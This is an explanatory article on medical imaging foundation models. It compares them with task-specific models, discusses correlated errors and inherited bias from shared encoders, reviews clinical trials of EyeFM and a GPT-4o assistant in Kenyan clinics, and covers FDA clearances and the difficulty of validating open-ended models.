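VOLMO scored higher than RETFound on nine of the 12 conditions in the paper's detailed results, although the count given in the paper's text is eight. RETFound was better at recognising blocked vessels, haemorrhages and, narrowly, glaucoma. One model can therefore match or beat a set of separate models on most of these tasks, and VOLMO is small enough to run on a laptop.

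The comparison doesn't show that sharing one set of weights caused the improvement, because VOLMO is also several times larger than RETFound, processes images in more detail and was trained on captions as well as labels. A direct test would train 12 separate copies of VOLMO, each on one condition, and compare them with the shared version.

The RETFound classifiers shared one encoder, which Qin and colleagues kept fixed while training only the output layers. Fine-tuning a separate encoder for each condition lowered the average from 80.9 to 78.2, though a more careful fine-tuning recipe might have changed that result.

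Both approaches did much worse on images from UK Biobank, which supplied no labelled training images. VOLMO's score fell from 90.3 to 64.6 for macular degeneration and from 92.3 to 49.9 for diabetic retinopathy. RETFound kept a small lead on diabetic retinopathy, but the test had only 241 images, and the scores varied by about 9 points when the team resampled the images.

### Broad models for body scans

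Sharing one set of weights across tasks is especially attractive for CT because one scan shows many organs and doctors usually order it to answer a single question. Percival, a model from the University of Pennsylvania, is meant to look for everything else. According to Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026), the team trained it on about 400,000 scans from about 50,000 patients. The model found traces of chronic kidney disease and an irregular heartbeat, neither of which is a usual reason for a CT scan.

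Percival is a vision-language model trained contrastively on CT scans and their reports. *Generalizable CT Vision-Language Modeling for Population Health and Disease Risk*, a preprint, reports that in more than 20,000 people whose scans were held out of training, Percival's embeddings were associated with body size, several laboratory results and later illness. One set of features evidently carries information about many diseases, including some that the reports may never mention.

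This is still a long way from a screening tool. An embedding that reflects age and body size will correlate with dozens of diseases without detecting any of them. Penn Medicine says Percival flagged pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia much more reliably than TotalSegmentator, but the comparison is weak because TotalSegmentator was built to outline anatomy. Percival is still in preclinical testing, and its developers hope to test it further in early 2027.

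Merlin, a Stanford model for abdominal CT, has had a broader external test. Yee writes in *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would* that Merlin's developers reported consistently strong performance on more than 44,000 scans from several outside sites.

General models can fail almost completely when the type of image changes. *How Well Do Segmentation Foundation Models Generalize* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 13 organs without fine-tuning, using CT or MRI scans and PET scans taken of the same patients in the same session. VISTA3D had an average Dice score of 0.838 on CT but 0.010 on the matching PET scans. Because the patients and organs were the same, the difference had to come from the images or from how the model handled them.

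The team also trained task-specific nnU-Nets on ten labelled cases from elsewhere. These scored 0.686 on CT, well below VISTA3D, but 0.605 on the matching PET scans, where the best of the five general models scored 0.410. VISTA3D's developers had tested it only on CT, so its failure on PET is unsurprising. The result still matters to a hospital choosing software, because ten labelled cases were enough to train a better PET tool than any of the five general models.

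### Bowel injuries on trauma scans

In *Beyond Calibration*, Raythatha, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied bowel injuries in trauma patients, a task where a general model should be useful because examples are scarce. Only 71 of the 3,147 patients in their training data had such an injury. These injuries are dangerous to miss and look different from one patient to the next.

The team compared two foundation models with three task-specific ones on 100 CT scans, 42 of which showed a bowel injury. They used MedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and text, zero-shot, and trained a linear probe on fixed embeddings from Rad-DINO. All 58 patients without a bowel injury had an injured liver, spleen or kidney, so the team also measured specificity on 50 people with no abdominal injury or disease.

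| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity, other organ injured | Specificity, healthy abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, zero-shot | 0.64 | 90.5% | 32.8% | 84% |
| Rad-DINO, linear probe | 0.68 | 78.6% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 0.64 | 73.8% | 55.2% | 96% |
| Competition-winning ensemble | 0.64 | 40.5% | 87.9% | 100% |
| Transformer | 0.58 | 42.9% | 75.9% | 100% |

MedCLIP detected 38 of the 42 bowel injuries but also flagged 39 of the 58 patients whose bowel was intact. When another organ was injured, specificity was lower by 51 percentage points for MedCLIP, 50 for Rad-DINO, and 12 to 41 for the task-specific models. Raythatha and colleagues call this problem organ confusion and suggest that broad pretraining enables a model to detect torn tissue and free fluid but not to identify which organ is damaged.

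The models' AUCs don't support the idea that foundation models are more prone than task-specific ones to mistaking an injury in another organ for a bowel injury. The patients without a bowel injury all had another injured organ, so a model that made this mistake more often should have a lower AUC. The two foundation models had AUCs at least as high as those of the task-specific models. The ensemble raised few false alarms mainly because it flagged few patients, and it missed 25 of the 42 bowel injuries. Much of the difference in specificity could come from where each model's threshold was set.

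The study shows that all five models raised more false alarms when another organ was injured. A developer who tested them only against healthy people would have found a specificity of 84% or more. That comparison is imperfect because the 50 healthy scans came from the data used to train every model except MedCLIP.

At the normal rate of bowel injury, 2.3%, MedCLIP would flag about 677 of every 1,000 patients, and about 21 of them would have the injury, a precision of 3%. About 0.7% of the patients it did not flag would have a bowel injury, compared with 2.3% of all patients, so the team suggests it might help rule these injuries out. The calculation assumes that every patient without a bowel injury has another organ injury. In practice many would have no other organ injury, so there would be fewer false alarms.

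None of the five models was good enough to rely on, but the study is a harsh test of both approaches. MedCLIP and Rad-DINO learned mostly from chest images and process a scan slice by slice. The ensemble was a partial rebuild of the system that won a competition on the same collection. The eight winning models in that competition averaged an AUC of 0.85 for bowel injuries. The poor results may therefore reflect the difficulty of this set of patients more than the use of shared weights.

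### When the shared part is wrong

Models that share an encoder can also share its mistakes, whatever their average accuracy. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford report that gave foundation models their name, describes this sharing as part of a trend it calls homogenisation. Machine learning led developers to use the same learning algorithms for many purposes, deep learning led them to use the same network designs, and foundation models lead them to use the same trained model. Every application built on that model can benefit from its improvements but can also inherit its defects.

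Moor and colleagues give the same warning about their own proposal, that any failure in a generalist model would spread widely through the applications built on it. Those applications would include small specialist models that use its embeddings. If an encoder gives a lesion and a harmless artefact the same embedding, no classifier that uses only that embedding can tell them apart, however many labelled examples it is trained on. Full fine-tuning might restore the distinction because it changes the encoder.

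Shared mistakes make a second check less useful. Suppose two products each miss 10% of cancers. If p is the chance that one product misses a cancer and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If the two products' mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), they both miss the same 1% of cancers. That share rises to 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if they always fail on the same patients. Each product is equally accurate in all three cases, but a hospital that bought the second one as a safeguard gets much less protection when their mistakes are correlated. A patient who goes to another hospital for a second opinion may also get the same wrong answer if both hospitals use the same encoder.

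No published medical study appears to have measured this correlation for products built on the same encoder. Researchers could measure it by running several products on the same patients and dividing the rate at which they all fail together by the rate expected if they failed independently. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, this ratio is 5.5.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and others, 2022) applied this kind of measure outside medicine and found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. The results for sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. Two companies that train separate models on the same public X-rays may therefore make the same mistakes. In a small example from the trauma study, MedCLIP and Rad-DINO both wrongly flagged a patient with a liver injury whose bowel was intact. The two models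 have different encoders, but both learned mainly from chest images.

Task-specific models can also spread the same flaw to many hospitals. The first version of Epic's sepsis model predicted only sepsis, but every hospital that used it got the same weights and the same reliance on antibiotic orders. A flaw in a foundation model's encoder could do wider damage because it could affect many diagnoses at each hospital.

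### Inherited bias

A model can also inherit lower accuracy for some groups of patients. Moor and colleagues expect this risk to be greater for generalist models than for conventional ones, because their training datasets will be too large and complex to check thoroughly. They also cite an evaluation in which social bias could increase with model size, which is a reason for concern, although it tested general AI models rather than medical ones.

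Some direct evidence comes from chest X-rays. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that these models consistently underdiagnosed marginalised groups compared with radiologists. The underdiagnosis was worse for patients in more than one such group, such as Black women. It appeared across many diseases, as one would expect if the shared features caused it. But the study compared the models with radiologists, so it can't show whether separately trained models would have been fairer. Moor and colleagues acknowledge that conventional medical AI has already harmed marginalised patients.

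Sharing weights can also spread a bias to a task whose own labels are fair. Suppose an encoder learned from few images of dark skin and represents rashes on dark skin poorly. A developer could collect a balanced set of labelled rashes, train a linear probe on the embeddings and still get a model that is less accurate for patients with dark skin. The developer would discover this only by measuring accuracy separately for each group.

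### Tested more, repaired once?

Defenders of shared models can reply that wide use makes faults easier to find and cheaper to fix. If 100 separate products each have a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year, an average of one will fail each year. If all 100 depend on one encoder with the same 1% chance, the average is the same, but either none fail or all of them do. If the developers pool their testing and halve the encoder's chance of a fault, the average falls to one product every two years. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well hospitals could cope with losing all 100 at once.

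Pathology offers some support for the claim about testing, because several research groups have tested the same public encoders for hospital signals. Few researchers would have had reason to examine a private model for a single cancer that closely. But this scrutiny depends on access, which outsiders don't have when a company keeps its encoder private. Wide use isn't enough either, as the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model showed. Moor and colleagues call for continuous auditing after release and suggest prizes for people who find prompts that expose failures.

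A repair to the encoder requires further work on every product built on it. Retraining the encoder can change what the numbers in an embedding mean, but a linear probe trained on the old embeddings keeps its old weights. If the 17th number used to rise with fluid in the lungs and now rises with heart size, the old probe will give wrong answers without any error message. Developers therefore have to retrain each probe and reset its threshold. Products with a fine-tuned copy of the encoder keep the original fault until their developers repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired encoder.

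A model like VOLMO has no separate classifiers to retrain, so both fixes and new mistakes affect every task immediately. Extra training to improve the detection of blocked vessels could make the model worse at recognising glaucoma, so its developers would have to retest all 12 conditions after a change meant for one. Hospitals can reduce this work by saving their labelled test cases and rerunning them after each update. They would still need to add new cases from time to time, because old images can't be used to test how the updated model performs on images from scanners installed since.

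## Have foundation models improved care, and what have regulators cleared?

An accurate model improves care only if clinicians use its answers and patients do better. In one randomised trial, a foundation model for eye disease made doctors much more accurate. In a larger trial, a language-model assistant improved clinicians' notes but did not measurably reduce treatment failures. Clinicians in both control groups worked without the AI assistant, so the results don't show whether a foundation model is better than task-specific software. The FDA has started to clear products built on foundation models, including ones from Aidoc and DeepHealth that check scans for a fixed list of findings.

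### An eye model in a screening clinic

The EyeFM model takes five kinds of eye image, along with text, and helps ophthalmologists diagnose patients and write reports. Wu, Qian and colleagues pretrained it on 14.5 million images paired with clinical text, about nine times as many images as RETFound was trained on (*An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance*, 2025). They tested it in a trial at one screening centre in China with 668 people at high risk of retinal disease. Eight ophthalmologists used EyeFM and eight provided standard care.

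| Outcome | With EyeFM | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Correct referral decision | 92.2% | 80.5% |
| Patients who followed self-management advice | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Patients who followed referral advice | 33.7% | 20.2% |

The difference in diagnosis amounts to one more correct answer for every six patients. It is also unlikely to be due to the luck of which doctors landed in which group. One doctor's patients tend to have similar results, so 668 patients seen by 16 doctors provide less information than 668 independent ones. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

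design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of patients per doctor (about 42 here) and ρ is the correlation between results for the same doctor's patients. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be about 3, and the standard error of the difference would rise from 2.8 to 4.8 percentage points. The observed difference of 16.8 points is still far larger.

The follow-up results are the closest the trial came to measuring a benefit to patients. Better reports may have made the advice easier to follow, but even in the EyeFM group only about a third of patients followed referral advice. Ashraf, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology*, point out that the trial did not measure patients' eyesight or the progression of their disease. The trial also covered only common retinal diseases, mostly in middle-aged people. Developers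 can most easily collect labels and build task-specific models for common diseases, so the trial did not test EyeFM where a broad model should have its greatest advantage.

### The missing comparison

AlphaGalileo's *Ophthalmic Foundation Models*, which summarises a review of the field, calls this trial the strongest clinical evidence for any of the eye models it covers. But the trial compared doctors who had EyeFM with doctors who had no AI, so a cheaper model trained to detect a few common diseases might have produced some or all of the same improvement.

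AEYE-DS is autonomous software that checks for one disease, diabetic retinopathy. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports three prospective studies of it. Three readers, who could not see the software's output, set the correct answer for each patient by majority vote. The results can't be compared directly with those of the EyeFM trial, because these studies measured how often the software alone was right and the trial measured how often assisted doctors were right.

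A direct comparison would need one group of doctors without AI, one with task-specific software and one with a foundation model. If they correctly diagnosed 75%, 88% and 92% of patients respectively, only 4 points of the foundation model group's 17-point gain over no AI would come from using it instead of task-specific software. A trial would need about 880 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 4-point difference, and more after correcting for patients who share a doctor. The EyeFM trial had about 330 per group.

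### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The second trial tested a general-purpose model on patients of all ages with almost any complaint. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma. The team randomly assigned 103 officers to use the clinics' electronic record system with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

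The assistant read what the officer typed and automatically responded with a green, yellow or red signal and suggestions. Its developers adapted GPT-4o with a prompt containing instructions, definitions of each colour and a few worked examples. This is a practical use of in-context learning, although the examples taught the model how to grade its warnings, not how to recognise a new disease.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the assisted group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, or no effect.

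The assistant looks worse than the control in the raw percentages but better after adjustment, possibly because the ratio of assisted to control patients varied between clinics. One clinic had 585 control patients and 90 assisted ones, while another had 401 and 1,088. If treatment failed more often at clinics with many assisted patients, the raw figures would make the assistant look worse than it was. Because the direction of the result depends on the adjustment, it is weak evidence that the assistant improved care.

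The team designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could not reliably detect a much smaller effect. The estimated effect was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Detecting a reduction of that size, from 2% to 1.5%, would take roughly 32,000 patients, with the same allowance for clustering.

Expert reviewers preferred the notes written with the assistant, which had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may reflect better writing more than better decisions. Correct antibiotic use did not differ significantly. Antibiotic costs fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run, though the $0.04 excludes the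 other costs of providing the system.

The officers often didn't follow the assistant's advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 responses that came with a red warning and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow it justified in only 28% of cases. A more accurate model might do little for patients unless the clinics also find out why officers don't follow good advice.

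The assistant did not appear to cause any serious adverse events, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues also note that the clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement, and that newer models will probably do better than GPT-4o. Because current models are far more capable, the trial provides little evidence of what they would achieve.

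A general-purpose assistant is also harder to evaluate than a pneumonia detector because it has no obvious outcome to measure. Results for one disease miss most of what the assistant does. Deaths and hospital admissions can be counted across all diseases, but they are so rare in primary care that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients.

### What the FDA has cleared

Aidoc, an Israeli company, makes software that flags CT scans that may show urgent problems so that radiologists can read them sooner. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a version for the chest, abdomen and pelvis that covers 11 findings: diverticulitis, abscess, appendicitis, poor blood supply to the bowel, an obstructing kidney stone, obstruction of the small or large bowel, injuries to the spleen, liver or kidney, and pelvic fracture. Aidoc packages these with three findings that the FDA had cleared earlier.

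The FDA did not require evidence that patients did better. Aidoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Aidoc compared its product to its own earlier detector for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. That detector had only one output, but it was also fine-tuned from a foundation model. Aidoc therefore used a foundation model first as a better starting point for a narrow product, and then as the basis for one with many outputs.

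According to Aidoc's summary, published by the FDA, the company trained the software on images labelled for each finding. For each finding, it tested the software on 280 scans from six American sites, about half of them positive. Many scans were used for several findings, so there were 1,769 in all. Three senior radiologists decided the correct answers. Across the findings, AUCs ranged from 0.974 to almost 1.0, sensitivity from 94.0% to 99.3%, and specificity from 95.7% to 99.3%.

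These results are excellent, but the test was not fully external. The test scans had to differ from the training scans in either date or hospital, so some could have come from hospitals that supplied training data. The software's role is also limited, since it doesn't diagnose and radiologists still read every scan. A scan it fails to flag keeps its normal place in the queue.

The FDA cleared a separate Aidoc product for four more findings on CT: air around a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a broken or dislocated shoulder. In September 2026, the American company DeepHealth received clearance for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model. The software marks nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and abnormalities in the centre of the chest or around the lungs. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution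 from DeepHealth* (2026) cites the company's claim that European customers use the same underlying model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

All these products replace narrow models only in that one system produces many predefined outputs. A radiologist can't ask Aidoc's software to measure a gallbladder wall, for example. DeepHealth's four categories are fewer than the 14 diseases that a version of CheXNet scored in 2017, though CheXNet was a research model. The foundation model may make it cheaper to develop software for the next finding, but the company still has to test that software and get permission to sell it.

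### Why false alarms add up

Checking for more findings gives the software more chances to be wrong about a healthy patient. If finding i has specificity sᵢ and errors on different findings are independent, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ

Even with a specificity of 98% for each of 11 findings, about 20% of normal scans (1 − 0.98¹¹) would have at least one false alarm. With the actual specificities in Aidoc's test, the figure is 24%.

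| Number of findings | Normal scans with a false alarm, at 98% specificity each | Specificity each finding needs to keep this at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 11 | 20% | 99.5% |
| 14 | 25% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.95% |

The share of normal scans with a false alarm depends on the assumption that the detectors make mistakes independently. It would be 2% if all 11 detectors made their mistakes on the same scans, with 11 false alarms on each, and 22% if no two ever made a mistake on the same scan. Detectors that share an encoder may tend to fail together, which would reduce the number of normal scans flagged. Aidoc's test also measured specificity partly on patients with other diseases, and the detectors may make fewer errors on completely normal scans.

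For a radiologist, the more useful number is the share of flagged scans that contain something urgent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show one of the 11 findings and the software flags 97 of them. It also flags about 180 of the 900 normal scans, so only 35% of its flags are correct. This may be acceptable for software that only changes the reading order, but would be much less so if every flag led to another test.

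Eleven separate products with the same specificities would have the same problem, so the problem is not an argument for task-specific models. Aidoc says in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026) that its software produces roughly a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition software. If that refers to the false-alarm rate for each finding, the competing products would have a specificity of only about 80%. The published FDA summary contains no comparison that could confirm Aidoc's claim.

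### Software that drafts reports

Companies are also developing foundation models that draft the radiologist's report. The FDA has granted several of these products a breakthrough designation, which gives the developer closer contact with the agency and priority in review, but not permission to sell the product.

Aidoc's First Read, which received breakthrough designation in June 2026, writes preliminary text from chest X-rays. The company wants it to cover more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). In November, Harrison.ai announced a designation for software that also uses earlier scans and the patient's history. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) states that the software is for investigational use only. It also reports that only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing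 authorisation, compared with two of the company's four.

Harrison.ai reports that its draft reports cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In an internal test on 14 important findings, the drafts included on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. These figures are promising but don't measure the possible harms. A radiologist can save time by checking less carefully, and a draft that mentions more abnormalities may also mention more that aren't there.

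Regulators have already cleared some software that produces reports. *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports* (Reuter, 2026) describes a product that finds and characterises lesions on breast ultrasound scans and automates the reporting. This task is much narrower than describing everything on a chest X-ray.

### How could anyone validate an open-ended model?

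Aidoc could test its software because it had a list of findings. It collected about 140 positive scans for each finding and asked radiologists for the right answers. Extending this method to 100 findings would require about 14,000 positive examples, although one scan can supply several. Examples of rare findings would take the longest to collect.

Specificity also becomes harder to establish. If a model checks for 100 findings, each needs a specificity of about 99.95% to keep false alarms to 5% of normal scans. When a detector raises no false alarms on n negative scans, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, so showing 99.95% specificity takes nearly 6,000 negative scans without a false alarm. The same normal scans could be used for all 100 findings, but Aidoc's test had only 126 to 141 negative scans per finding. Even a perfect score on that many can't rule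 out a false-alarm rate of 2%.

A model that answers any question has no fixed list of questions to test. Testers could take a random sample of the questions clinicians ask and have experts grade the answers. This would measure average accuracy but could easily miss a dangerous weakness. If one question in 1,000 concerns a particular drug interaction, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one example. The model could be wrong about that interaction every time and still score 99%.

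Free text is also harder to grade than a yes-or-no answer. A report can identify a tumour correctly but put it in the wrong lung, or describe growth since an earlier scan when there was no earlier scan. Slightly rewording a question can change the answer, and some models give different answers to the same question. The Kenyan team reduced this variation with a fixed prompt, a set output format and a setting that made GPT-4o's choice of words less random. These measures make a model easier to test by making it less open-ended.

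The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026, covering risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The FDA asked for comments on the paper, which sets no rules. One idea in it is to judge a device's risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) and says it should inform how much evidence a company has to provide.

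By this standard, Aidoc's triage software is relatively low-risk because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. A system that ordered drugs without human approval would need much stronger evidence. Products that draft reports are harder to classify. Formally, the radiologist makes every decision, but the software acts more independently if a busy radiologist approves most drafts after a quick look. The opposite problem occurred in Kenya, where clinicians had full control and often rejected sound advice. A regulator would therefore need to test how people use a product as well as how accurate it is.

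The FDA is also considering whether some devices should have to demonstrate competence in their intended clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Doctors qualify by passing tests on a small sample of the problems they will face, and examiners can assume that a doctor who answers hard questions correctly will also manage the easy ones. That assumption is unsafe for AI models. GPT-5, for example, did far worse than medical students on simple questions about rare anatomy. A competence test for a model would therefore need to include many simple cases, especially unusual ones.

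Monitoring after release could find weaknesses that testing missed, provided that someone checks a sample of answers against later diagnoses. It would have to restart whenever the supplier changed the underlying model. It is still unsettled how much of this work manufacturers should do. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper and that their advice differed widely.
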